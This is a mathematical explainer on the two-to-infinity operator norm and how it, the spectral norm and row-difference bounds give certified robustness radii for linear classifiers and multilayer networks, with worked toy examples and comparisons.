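# The two-to-infinity operator norm in bounds on adversarial robustness

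## What does the two-to-infinity norm measure?

The two-to-infinity norm of a matrix is the Euclidean length of its longest row. For a linear layer of a neural network, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, this norm is the most that any single output can change when the input moves by one unit of Euclidean distance. The norm is therefore relevant to adversarial robustness, the study of whether small, deliberate changes to an input can change a classifier's answer. Statisticians refer to the norm by name, but robustness researchers mostly write about unit-norm rows, dual norms or max-norm constraints, so readers have to recognize the matrix norm themselves.

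### Perturbations, margins and certified radii

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel for a colour image. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) uses the standard setup, in which an adversary may replace the input x with x + δ, where the perturbation δ has size at most ε. What this limit allows depends on how the size of δ is measured. The ℓ1 length adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 length is the ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ length is the largest change to any single pixel.

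A toy example makes the rest concrete. Take a greyscale image of two by two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. A linear classifier sorts such images into three classes, and its weight matrix W has one row for each:

- top bar: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- left bar: (1, 0, 1, 0)
- diagonal: (1, 0, 0, 1)

For the image x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), the three scores, called logits, are Wx = (1.7, 1.0, 1.1). The classifier picks the class with the largest logit, "top bar", which leads the runner-up, "diagonal", by a margin of 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6. If an adversary darkens the top right pixel by 0.31 and brightens the bottom right one by 0.31, these two logits become 1.39 and 1.41, and the classifier picks "diagonal" instead. This perturbation has ℓ1 length 0.62, ℓ2 length 0.44 and ℓ∞ length 0.31.

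The three budgets allow very different attacks. With ε = 0.2, an adversary who changes all four pixels equally can move each by 0.05 under the ℓ1 budget, 0.1 under ℓ2 and 0.2 under ℓ∞. The gap grows with the size of the image. For an input of n numbers, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have a Euclidean length of √n · ε, and √n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, a small colour photograph made up of 3,072 numbers. A guarantee for one budget can therefore be nearly worthless for another.

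A certified radius is such a guarantee: a distance within which a proof shows that no perturbation changes the prediction. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, define certified accuracy at ε as the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε. At ε = 0 this is plain accuracy. (Their own certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because they rest on random sampling.)

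Most proofs of this kind use a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, each measured in a stated norm. When the input to a linear layer Wx + b changes by δ, the bias b cancels and the output changes by exactly Wδ. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ratio of the norm of Wδ to the norm of δ over all nonzero δ.

### Why the norm equals the longest row

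The p→q operator norm of W is the largest ℓq length of Wδ over all δ of ℓp length 1:

‖W‖p→q = max ‖Wδ‖q over ‖δ‖p = 1.

In the 2→∞ case the perturbation has Euclidean length 1, and of all the changes in the outputs only the largest counts.

Write w₁, …, wₘ for the rows of W. Output i changes by the inner product wᵢ·δ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|wᵢ·δ| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖2 · ‖δ‖2.

So when δ has length 1, no output can move further than the length of its own row, and none further than the length of the longest row. To see that some δ reaches this limit, let wₖ be the longest row and choose δ = wₖ / ‖wₖ‖2, a step of length 1 along that row. Output k then moves by (wₖ·wₖ) / ‖wₖ‖2 = ‖wₖ‖2. Hence

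‖W‖2→∞ = maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖2.

Cape, Tang and Priebe (2017) give the same proof of the formula in *The two-to-infinity norm and singular subspace geometry with applications to high-dimensional statistics*.

In the toy classifier, all three rows have length √2, about 1.41. The worst perturbation for the "top bar" logit brightens or darkens the two top pixels by 0.71ε each and moves the logit by 1.41ε. The other two logits move in the same direction by half as much. The prediction stays the same if the two leading logits each move by less than half the margin of 0.6, so 0.6 / (2√2), about 0.21, is a certified radius for the image above.

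Nearly the same argument works for other norms. For perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives |wᵢ·δ| ≤ ‖wᵢ‖1 · ‖δ‖∞, and the same two steps show that the ∞→∞ norm is the largest ℓ1 length of a row. The worst perturbation then changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.

### Five norms and what they cost

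The table compares the 2→∞ norm with the four norms that most often appear with it, for a matrix with m rows (outputs) and n columns (inputs). The last column gives each norm's value for the toy classifier.

| Norm | Formula | Cost | Perturbation and output it suits | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2→∞ | largest ℓ2 length of a row | one pass over the entries | ℓ2 budget, largest change in one output | 1.41 |
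| 2→2 (spectral) | largest singular value | an eigenvalue computation | ℓ2 budget, Euclidean change in all outputs | 2.00 |
| ∞→∞ | largest ℓ1 length of a row | one pass over the entries | ℓ∞ budget, largest change in one output | 2.00 |
| 1→2 | largest ℓ2 length of a column | one pass over the entries | ℓ1 budget, Euclidean change in all outputs | 1.73 |
| ∞→2 | largest ‖Ws‖2 over all vectors s of +1s and −1s | NP-hard | ℓ∞ budget, Euclidean change in all outputs | 3.46 |

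The norm in the last row is harder to compute than the others. The length ‖Wδ‖2 is a convex function of δ, so on a region with flat sides it takes its largest value at a corner. The set of perturbations of ℓ1 length at most 1 has only 2n corners, each of which changes a single pixel by 1, and checking them all gives the column formula for the 1→2 norm. The corresponding ℓ∞ set is a cube with 2ⁿ corners, one for every pattern of signs, which is too many to check for an image of realistic size. The 2→∞ norm needs no search over perturbations, because Cauchy–Schwarz gives the worst one for each output in closed form and only m outputs remain to compare.

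A cleverer method almost certainly cannot avoid the 2ⁿ corners in general. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, show why with a construction from graph theory. Any graph can be turned into a matrix W with one column per node and one row per edge, where each row has +1 at one end of the edge, −1 at the other and zeros elsewhere. A vector s of signs splits the nodes into two groups. An edge between the groups gives an entry of +2 or −2 in Ws, and an edge inside a group gives 0. So ‖Ws‖₂² is four times the number of edges that cross the split, and the ∞→2 norm is twice the square root of the largest number that any split can achieve. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it quickly in every case would also give fast solutions to a vast class of problems that computer scientists believe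 have none. For the ∞→2 norm, their theorem also rules out, unless P = NP, a polynomial-time approximation algorithm with a guaranteed relative error just under 1/132, or about 0.75 per cent.

The signs make the norm hard to compute. If W has no negative entries, as in the toy classifier, no pattern of signs gives a larger value than all +1s, so computing the norm takes a single multiplication. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) deals with such matrices. It also states that, for arbitrary matrices, exact computation is NP-hard whenever the input exponent is larger than the output exponent, which includes ∞→2.

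The 2→∞ norm is easy to compute because its output exponent is infinity. An output exponent that is merely larger than the input exponent is not enough. The 2→4 norm has one, but according to the survey of results in *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023), it is NP-hard to approximate to a precision that improves polynomially with the dimension. Hendrickx and Olshevsky report a conjecture by Daureen Steinberg that operator norms are computable in polynomial time in only three cases: p = 1, q = ∞, or p = q = 2. The four rows of the table that are easy to compute all fall under one of these.

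A certificate needs only an upper bound on the norm, and good ones exist for ∞→2. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami (2018), in *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms*, note that algorithms with a constant approximation factor are known when p ≥ 2 ≥ q, which includes ∞→2. Awasthi and colleagues need such a bound because they pass images through a projection matrix, certify an ℓ2 radius, and divide it by the ∞→2 norm of the projection to get an ℓ∞ radius. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, overestimates the square of that norm by a factor of at most π/2, and so the norm itself by at most the square root of π/2, about 1.25. Steunou and colleagues use two cruder bounds that take very little computation, the sum of the column lengths and √n times the spectral norm. For the toy classifier these give 4.73 and 4, against a true value of 3.46.

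### How it compares with the spectral norm

The spectral norm is the default in much of the robustness literature, and it starts from the same Euclidean budget. The two norms differ only in how they measure the output. For any vector v with m entries,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖2 ≤ √m · ‖v‖∞,

since the largest entry cannot exceed the Euclidean length, and the sum of m squares cannot exceed m times the largest square. Put v = Wδ and take the maximum over all δ of Euclidean length 1. The result is

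‖W‖2→∞ ≤ ‖W‖2 ≤ √m · ‖W‖2→∞.

Neither bound can be improved. If the rows are orthonormal (each of length 1 and at right angles to the others), then WWᵀ is the identity matrix, every singular value is 1, and both norms equal 1. If all m rows are copies of one row w, then Wδ contains w·δ repeated m times. Its Euclidean length is √m · |w·δ|, which has a maximum of √m · ‖w‖2 over unit vectors δ, while the 2→∞ norm is ‖w‖2.

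Between these extremes, the ratio of the spectral norm to the 2→∞ norm depends on the angles between the rows. The matrix WWᵀ holds the inner products of the rows, with the squared row lengths on its diagonal. Its largest diagonal entry is the square of the 2→∞ norm, and its largest eigenvalue is the square of the spectral norm. Pointing rows of fixed length in the same direction therefore raises the spectral norm but leaves the 2→∞ norm unchanged. If all m rows have the same length and every pair has the same cosine c ≥ 0, the spectral norm is √(1 + (m − 1)c) times the 2→∞ norm. In the toy classifier, m is 3 and c is 1/2, so the ratio is √2, with a spectral norm of 2.00 and a 2→∞ norm of 1.41. With ten classes, the ratio is 1.38 for a cosine of 0.1 and 2.35 for a cosine of 0.5, and its maximum is 3.16.

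Two neighbouring inequalities are useful when an author reports some other norm. Cape and colleagues also bound the spectral norm by √n times the length of the longest column, which can be the better bound when the matrix has fewer columns than rows. And the maximum absolute row sum satisfies

‖W‖2→∞ ≤ ‖W‖∞→∞ ≤ √n · ‖W‖2→∞,

where the factor depends on the number of inputs instead of the number of outputs.

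Rotating the input space changes neither the spectral norm nor the 2→∞ norm. Rotating the output space also preserves the spectral norm but can change the 2→∞ norm, because it mixes the rows. Cape and colleagues give a two-by-two example in which applying an orthogonal matrix to the outputs raises the 2→∞ norm from 1.41 to 1.58. The 2→∞ norm therefore depends on which quantities are treated as individual outputs. This is not a problem in a classifier, since each logit belongs to a class and the prediction depends on the individual logits.

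Statisticians also value the norm because it measures error row by row. In high-dimensional statistics, a matrix often has one row per variable or network node, and an estimate with a small spectral-norm error can still be poor for one of them. Cape and colleagues use the 2→∞ norm to bound the error in the leading r singular vectors of a covariance matrix of d variables. Under assumptions that include a few dominant directions spread over many variables, their bound is of order √(r³/d) times the spectral-norm bound. For r = 3 and d = 10,000, this factor is about 0.05, ignoring constants.

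### Notation and transposes

The notation is ambiguous. Many authors, including Hendrickx and Olshevsky, separate the exponents with a comma and write ‖W‖2,∞ for the operator norm. Others use L2,∞ to mean the largest ℓ2 norm among groups of entries. The two agree when the groups are rows, but the corresponding definitions differ for other exponents. For example, the 2→2 operator norm is the spectral norm, while the L2,2 norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

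Some authors group by columns, and then L2,∞ means the longest column, which is the 1→2 norm. The two are related by a transpose, as Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, point out in a paper on estimating them for matrices too large to write down:

‖W‖2→∞ = ‖Wᵀ‖1→2.

The rule matters because a weight matrix can store the weights for each output as a row or as a column. Steunou and colleagues store the weights of each class as a column of a matrix U, so the most that one logit can move is the length of the longest column of U, which is the 2→∞ norm of Uᵀ. Applying the row formula to U would give a number that does not measure how far any single logit can move. In the toy classifier, the same mistake gives 1.73 instead of 1.41. The safe procedure is to find the row or column that holds the weights for one output and take its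 length.

The term "max-norm" is also ambiguous. Cape and colleagues write ‖A‖max for the largest absolute entry of A. Tsyganov and colleagues use the term for the smallest possible value of ‖U‖2→∞ · ‖V‖2→∞ over all factorizations A = UVᵀ. In neural network training, a max-norm constraint usually caps the length of the weight vector that feeds each neuron, which bounds the 2→∞ norm of the weight matrix itself.

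## When does it give a better guarantee than the spectral norm?

The 2→∞ norm (the row norm, for short) is never larger than the spectral norm, but it often gives a smaller certified radius, even though the radius has the norm in its denominator. This is because the row norm limits the change in each logit separately, which allows the top logit to fall by the full amount while a rival rises by the full amount. The spectral norm partly rules this out by limiting the Euclidean length of all the changes together. For a single linear classifier, the exact distance to the decision boundary has a simple formula, so it is easy to see how far each certified radius falls short of it.

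### Two bounds and the exact distance

Suppose a classifier with logits Wx + b predicts class k. For each other class j, marginⱼ is the logit of k minus the logit of j, and the margin is the smallest of these values. A perturbation δ changes marginⱼ by (wₖ − wⱼ)·δ. The prediction stays the same as long as every marginⱼ is positive.

Since no single logit can move by more than ‖W‖2→∞ times the length of δ, a lead can shrink by at most twice that amount. This gives the first certified radius:

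margin / (2‖W‖2→∞).

Yu and Gao (2020) use the same factor of 2 in *Improve the Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Neural Network with L2,∞ Normalization*, where they divide the margin by twice a bound on the change in any one output.

The spectral norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole vector of changes, Wδ. If that vector has length r, two of its entries can differ by at most √2 · r. This happens when one entry is r/√2, the other is −r/√2 and the rest are zero. The second radius is therefore

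margin / (√2 ‖W‖2).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives this radius for whole networks, with the network's Lipschitz constant in place of ‖W‖2.

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that covers both constants. If a network has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓp norm, the certified radius is c · margin / L with c = 2^(1/p) / 2, which is 1/√2 for ℓ2 and 1/2 for ℓ∞. The paper measures inputs and outputs in the same norm, but c depends only on the output norm, because that norm limits how far apart two outputs can move. The row norm measures outputs in ℓ∞, so its constant is 1/2 even though the perturbation budget is measured in ℓ2.

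The exact distance needs no limit on the logits at all. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the lead over rival j falls fastest when δ points from wₖ towards wⱼ, and it then falls by ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖2 per unit of distance. It reaches zero after marginⱼ / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖2, so the exact distance is

the smallest value of marginⱼ / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖2 over all rivals j.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove this as a lemma in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* and describe the numerator as a distance to cover and the denominator as a speed. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on finding small adversarial perturbations, gives the geometric version. The inputs that the classifier assigns to class k form a polyhedron, each rival class can contribute one flat face, and the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is its distance to the nearest face.

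The nearest face need not belong to the runner-up, because the lead over a class with a lower logit may shrink faster as the input changes. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, aims its targeted attacks at the nine rivals with the highest logits. Melamed and colleagues instead take the top 100 rivals and divide each lead by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs. They then attack the nine rivals with the smallest ratios. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they show two images on which AutoAttack fails and their attack succeeds, with target classes that ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Across their experiments, attacks using the new ordering succeeded on every image that AutoAttack broke and on several more, and on ImageNet they took about a fifth of the time.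 The linear formula is only an approximation near each image for these deep networks, but it still chose better targets.

### When each bound is larger

Comparing the two denominators shows that the row norm gives the larger radius only when

√2 ‖W‖2→∞ < ‖W‖2.

For m classes, the spectral norm is at most √m times the row norm. With two classes, the row norm can therefore give at best an equal guarantee. With more classes, which norm gives the better guarantee depends on the angles between the rows.

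A linear classifier with no bias and a weight matrix W with rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0) gives the input x = (1, 1) logits of 3, 1 and 2, so it picks the first of the three classes with a margin of 1. The longest row has length √5, or 2.236, so the row-norm radius is 1 / (2 × 2.236) = 0.224. The columns of W are at right angles and have lengths √12 and √2, so the spectral norm is √12, or 3.464, and the spectral radius is 1 / (√2 × 3.464) = 0.204. The row-norm radius is therefore about a tenth larger.

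Both bounds are poor, however. The first row differs from the second by (0, 2) and from the third by (0, 1). The first class leads the other two by 2 and 1, and dividing each lead by the length of the corresponding difference gives 1, so the exact distance is 1. Moving x to (1, 0) brings all three logits to 2. The spectral norm is large because the first input has a weight of 2 for every class. Changing that input changes all the logits equally, so it cannot affect the prediction. The row norm also includes this weight, but only once.

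The same classifier also shows that a class other than the runner-up can have the nearest decision boundary. If the second class has a bias of 0.5, its logit rises to 1.5 and it remains in third place. The top class's lead over it is then 1.5 and shrinks at a rate of 2, so the boundary between them is at a distance of 0.75, while the boundary with the runner-up is still at 1.

The 2×2 identity matrix with input (1, 0) gives the opposite result. The margin is again 1, and both norms equal 1. The spectral norm certifies a radius of 1/√2, or 0.707, which is exact because the nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.5). The row norm certifies only 0.5. An adversary can move one logit at the full rate only by putting the whole perturbation into one input coordinate, which leaves the other logit unchanged. The row-norm bound is exact only when both logits can move at the full rate at once, as when the two leading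 classes have opposite rows w and −w and no row is longer.

The pattern is clearer in a family of classifiers with ten classes, where each row has length 1, every pair of rows has the same cosine c, and the margin is 1. The difference between any two rows then has length √(2(1 − c)), and the radii are as follows.

| Cosine between rows | Row-norm radius | Spectral radius | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
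| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.24 |

The row norm gives a larger radius than the spectral norm once c exceeds 1/(m − 1), which is 0.11 for ten classes. Its radius is 0.5 for every c. As the rows become more alike, the radius from the spectral norm shrinks while the exact distance grows, because the part the rows share increases the spectral norm but cancels in the margins. So in this family, the row norm gives the better guarantee exactly where both bounds are furthest from the exact distance.

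*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) similarly contrasts the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm, which, like the row norm, does not depend on the angles between rows.

### Random weights and many classes

Random weights give a rough idea of how the comparison changes with the number of classes. Let W have m rows, one per class, and n columns, one per input feature, with independent standard normal entries. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2024) uses a result from random matrix theory that the spectral norm of a large matrix of this kind is about √m + √n. A typical row has length √n. With these values, the condition above becomes √m > (√2 − 1)√n, so the row norm gives the better guarantee when m is more than about 0.17n. Changing the variance of the weights does not affect this threshold, since it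 multiplies both norms by the same factor.

With n = 512 features, the row norm gives the larger certified radius above about 88 classes. For ten classes, the spectral norm is about 25.8 and the row norm about 22.6, and the spectral-norm radius is about 24 per cent larger. For 1,000 classes, the spectral norm rises to about 54.2, and the row-norm radius is about 70 per cent larger. The difference between two random rows has length about √(2n) = 32, so the row-norm radius is about 71 per cent of the exact distance in both cases. The spectral-norm radius is about 88 per cent of it with ten classes and 42 per cent with 1,000.

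All these figures are approximations, and they slightly overstate the row norm's advantage, because the longest of many random rows is longer than a typical one. With 1,000 rows, the longest has length about 25 instead of 22.6, which cuts the advantage from 70 to about 55 per cent. The same correction moves the crossover from 88 classes to roughly 150.

Abduweili and Liu also apply the random-matrix formula to trained networks, but they assume that the entries of the Jacobian still behave like suitable random numbers, and they leave a detailed test of this assumption to future work. Training gives the rows of a classifier a structure that a random matrix lacks, so the threshold of 0.17n can't replace computing both norms.

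### The usual reasons for preferring the row norm

Three reasons for using the row norm are weaker for certification than they first appear. Tsyganov and colleagues give two of them. Unlike the spectral and Frobenius norms, the row norm does not grow with the number of rows in a tall matrix, and it gives finer control over individual rows. The third reason, also a common one, is that it takes little computation.

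The first one holds if the row lengths stay fixed as the number of rows grows, and it explains the result for 1,000 random classes. But it applies only if the rows are the logits. Tsyganov and colleagues arrange the Jacobian of an image classifier with one row per input value and one column per class. For CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the matrix is tall, with 3,072 rows and 100 columns. Its longest row measures how strongly one input value affects all the logits together, which suits an ℓ1 budget. With one row per logit, the matrix is wide, and its ratio of classes to inputs is 0.03. If its entries looked random, the spectral norm would give the larger ℓ2 radius.

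More classes also make certification harder, whichever norm is used. Adding a class to an existing classifier can reduce the margin but cannot increase it, unless the new class scores highest. *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures* (2018) notes that the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors also grows as classes are added, which makes its conditions for correct classification stricter. This distance can be at most twice the length of the longest weight vector.

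The saving in computation is real, and so is the benefit of an exact value. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, multiplies a vector by W and its transpose over and over. Each estimate is the stretch that W applies to one particular vector, so it can be too low but never too high. A norm that is too low gives a radius that is too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, reject power iteration for this reason and compute guaranteed upper bounds instead. The row norm of a stored matrix has no such problem. But for a linear classifier the exact distance is nearly as cheap. It takes one subtraction and one length for each rival, so cost is no reason to settle for the row-norm radius. (Convolutions are harder, because programs do not usually store them as a full matrix.)

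Taking the maximum row length discards most of the separate control of each output. Using the individual row lengths gives a better radius, the smallest value of marginⱼ / (‖wₖ‖2 + ‖wⱼ‖2). In the example with three classes, this raises the row-norm radius from 0.224 to 0.236. The exact distance is 1, so almost all of the gap remains, because the bound adds the lengths of the two rows instead of using the length of their difference.

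### Applying the norm to row differences

The remedy is to apply the 2→∞ norm to a different matrix. Let D have one row wᵢ − wⱼ for every pair of classes. Its outputs are the differences between logits, which decide the prediction, and ‖D‖2→∞ is the largest distance between any two rows of W. No margin can change faster than this, so

margin / ‖D‖2→∞

is a certified radius. It is never smaller than the row-norm radius, because the triangle inequality gives ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖2 ≤ 2‖W‖2→∞. Nor is it ever smaller than the spectral radius. The difference wᵢ − wⱼ equals Wᵀ times a vector with +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and Wᵀ has the same spectral norm as W, so ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖2 ≤ √2 ‖W‖2.

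In the example with three classes, the largest row difference is 2, which gives a radius of 0.5, more than twice what either norm of W gives. For the identity matrix, the largest row difference gives a radius of 0.707, which is exact. The radius computed this way is also exact for every row of the table above and for the classifier of two-by-two images, where it is 0.42, while the row norm and the spectral norm both certify 0.21.

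The remaining gap has two causes. D includes pairs of classes that do not involve the predicted class, and the formula divides the smallest lead by the largest difference even when they belong to different rival classes. In the example, the lead of 1 belongs to the third class and the difference of 2 to the second. Dividing each lead by the difference for the same rival, then taking the smallest result, removes both causes and gives the exact distance. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses the same row-difference bound for the last layer of a deep network, where it gives only a lower limit on the distance.

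### Changes to the weights that leave predictions alone

Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v·x to every logit, so no prediction or margin changes. D does not change either, but both norms of W do. Subtracting (2, 0) from each row in the example leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The row norm becomes 1, the spectral norm becomes √2, and both radii rise to 0.5.

For the spectral norm, the best vector to subtract from every row is the average row. In the family of ten classes above, subtracting it makes the spectral radius exact at every cosine, so the row norm never gives a better guarantee. The row norm's earlier advantage came entirely from the part that the rows had in common. For 1,000 random rows, the average is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little and the row norm still gives the better guarantee. Comparing the two norms is therefore fairer after this subtraction,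 which takes almost no computation.

Halving both W and b halves the logits, the margins and every norm of W, but leaves the predictions, the exact distances and the certified radii unchanged. A small row norm is therefore no evidence of robustness by itself, and only the ratio of margin to norm can be compared between classifiers.

Matrices can be put on a common scale by fixing their Frobenius norm. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment on random Gaussian matrices in which gradient ascent raised either the spectral norm or the maximum absolute row sum, with the Frobenius norm held at its starting value. Over ten random starts, both norms rose whichever one was the target. Raising the row sum moved all the weight into a single row, while raising the spectral norm gave a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of one vector.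 In a matrix with a single nonzero row, the row norm and the spectral norm both equal the Frobenius norm, so the radius guaranteed by the spectral norm is larger by a factor of √2. In a rank-one matrix whose m rows all have the same length, the row norm is smaller than the spectral norm by a factor of √m. Two matrices can therefore have the same Frobenius and spectral norms but differ in which bound is better.

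Networks with several layers can also be rescaled between layers. With ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, halving one layer's weights and any biases, then doubling the next layer's weights, leaves the logits unchanged. Any certifier whose radii grow under such a rescaling is therefore suspect. Tobler and colleagues used this rescaling to expose a bug in Leino and colleagues' earlier certifier. They trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The true Lipschitz constants did not change meaningfully, but the certifier mishandled the small weights and computed constants that were far too low. On 10,000 test images, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget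 for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

### Budgets in the ℓ∞ norm

Many papers on robustness use an ℓ∞ budget instead. Because a perturbation's Euclidean length is at most √n times its ℓ∞ length, dividing any ℓ2 radius by √n gives a valid ℓ∞ radius. For the row norm this is

margin / (2√n ‖W‖2→∞).

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same conversion for a network with one hidden layer. Its spectral bound on the change in a margin is the product of ε, √n, the spectral norm of the first layer's weight matrix, and the length of the difference between two rows of the second layer's weight matrix.

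The maximum absolute row sum gives a radius without conversion, margin / (2‖W‖∞→∞), with the factor of 1/2 that Zhang and colleagues give for ℓ∞. This radius is never smaller than the converted one, because the maximum absolute row sum is at most √n times the row norm. The two are equal if some row with the greatest norm has entries of equal size, up to sign. If each row has only one nonzero entry, the row sum gives a radius √n times as large. For random Gaussian rows the gain is only about 25 per cent, because their absolute sums are about 0.8n against a converted value of n.

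The converted spectral norm can still give a larger radius than the maximum absolute row sum. Suppose two classes have rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), with a margin of 1. The spectral norm is 1, which gives a converted radius of 0.5, while the maximum absolute row sum is 1.414, which gives a radius of 0.354. Row differences again do better than both, because they give the exact ℓ∞ distance. This distance is the smallest value of marginⱼ / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖1, which is 0.707 here. In the first example, with rows (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the exact ℓ∞ distance is 1, while the converted spectral radius is 0.144, the converted row-norm radius is 0.158 and the row-sum radius is 0.167. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the distance formula for two classes and a general ℓp budget, with the dual norm in the denominator (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget).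 *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) uses the dual norms of row differences for linear classifiers with many classes.

Sometimes the ℓ∞ radius is small because the classifier is not robust, not because the bound is loose. Consider vectors of n entries, each 0 or 1, and a linear classifier that must recognise the all-ones vector. The natural choice gives every entry a weight of 1 and sets the threshold at n − 1/2. The weighted sum for the all-ones vector then exceeds the threshold by 1/2, and the ℓ1 norm of the weights is n, so the exact ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 1/(2n). For n = 784, the size of an MNIST image, this is about 0.0006. Yet any two of these vectors are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a classifier that compares distances to the known examples would have a radius of 1/2. Zhang and colleagues prove that no network, however deep, can certify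 more than 1/(2n) on data of this kind if every layer has a maximum absolute row sum of at most 1 and the activations act on one value at a time without amplifying changes.

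## Can row norms be multiplied through a network?

Row norms cannot be multiplied through a network to bound its Lipschitz constant. The usual way to bound that constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. This works for the spectral norm and for the maximum absolute row sum, but the product of the row norms can be smaller than the network's true constant, so a certifier that relied on it could report radii that are too large. A correct bound can use the row norm at only one layer, with the spectral norm for the layers before it and the maximum absolute row sum for the layers after it.

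### Why the product fails

Operator norms can be multiplied through a network when the norm that measures one layer's output also measures the next layer's input. The spectral norm uses ℓ2 length for both input and output, and the row sum uses ℓ∞ length for both. The row norm limits the ℓ∞ length of a layer's output, but using the next layer's row norm requires knowing the ℓ2 length of that layer's input.

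The product of the layers' row norms can be smaller than the norm of the whole network, as an example with four hidden values shows. The first layer has four rows, all equal to the same unit vector u, and the second layer has the single row (½, ½, ½, ½), which also has length 1. The product of the two row norms is therefore 1. But a step of length 1 along u raises every hidden value by 1, so the output rises by 4 × ½ = 2. The composed map is x ↦ 2u·x, which has norm 2. Adding a ReLU between the layers doesn't change this as long as all four hidden values stay positive.

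The hidden change in this example is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has an ℓ∞ length of 1 and an ℓ2 length of 2. The first layer's row norm limits only the ℓ∞ length. *Limit results for distributed estimation of invariant subspaces in multiple networks inference and PCA* (2022), a statistics paper, states in its notation section that the 2→∞ norm is "not sub-multiplicative", which is the technical term for this failure.

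To repair the product, take n hidden values that each move by at most r. Together they form a vector of length at most √n · r, and this is the length that the next layer's row norm needs. Each hidden layer of width n therefore adds a factor of √n. For L layers with row norms r₁, …, r_L and hidden widths n₁, …, n_{L−1}, no output moves by more than

r₁ r₂ ⋯ r_L · √(n₁ n₂ ⋯ n_{L−1})

per unit of ℓ2 distance. Yu and Gao prove the case of two square matrices, although a later lemma in the same paper, about robustness, omits the factor.

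If only the row norms and widths are known, no smaller factor is valid. Suppose the first layer consists of n copies of u, and every weight in the later layers is 1/√n. All rows then have length 1, and each layer after the first multiplies the change by √n. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the factor is about 32,000.

Learning theory has a similar result. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) shows that limiting the weights of each unit also limits the richness of the functions a network can express, regardless of the network's size, only if the limit is on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the norm used in the row sum. Yu and Gao's bound on this kind of richness uses row norms and again contains a factor of √n for every hidden layer.

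### The mixed-norm bound

Converting a bound from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ adds no extra factor, but converting it back to ℓ2 multiplies it by √n. A bound can therefore start in ℓ2, switch to ℓ∞ at some layer k and use ℓ∞ from then on.

This requires activations that are 1-Lipschitz in both norms, so that they never increase the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ distance between two vectors. ReLU qualifies, because it never moves two numbers further apart. Before layer k, each layer multiplies the ℓ2 length of the change by at most its spectral norm. At layer k, the largest change in any one output is at most the row norm times the ℓ2 length of the incoming change. After layer k, each layer multiplies the largest change by at most its row sum. No logit can therefore move by more than K times the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, where

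K = ‖W₁‖2 ⋯ ‖W_{k−1}‖2 · ‖W_k‖2→∞ · ‖W_{k+1}‖∞→∞ ⋯ ‖W_L‖∞→∞.

The certified radius is margin / (2K). The argument holds for every k from 1 to L, so a certifier may compute all L values and use the smallest.

Each of these values is at least as good as the repaired product of row norms. A layer's spectral norm is at most √(number of outputs) times its row norm, and its row sum is at most √(number of inputs) times its row norm. Substituting these bounds into K gives the product with one √n for each hidden layer. The repaired product is therefore useful only when the row norms are all that is known.

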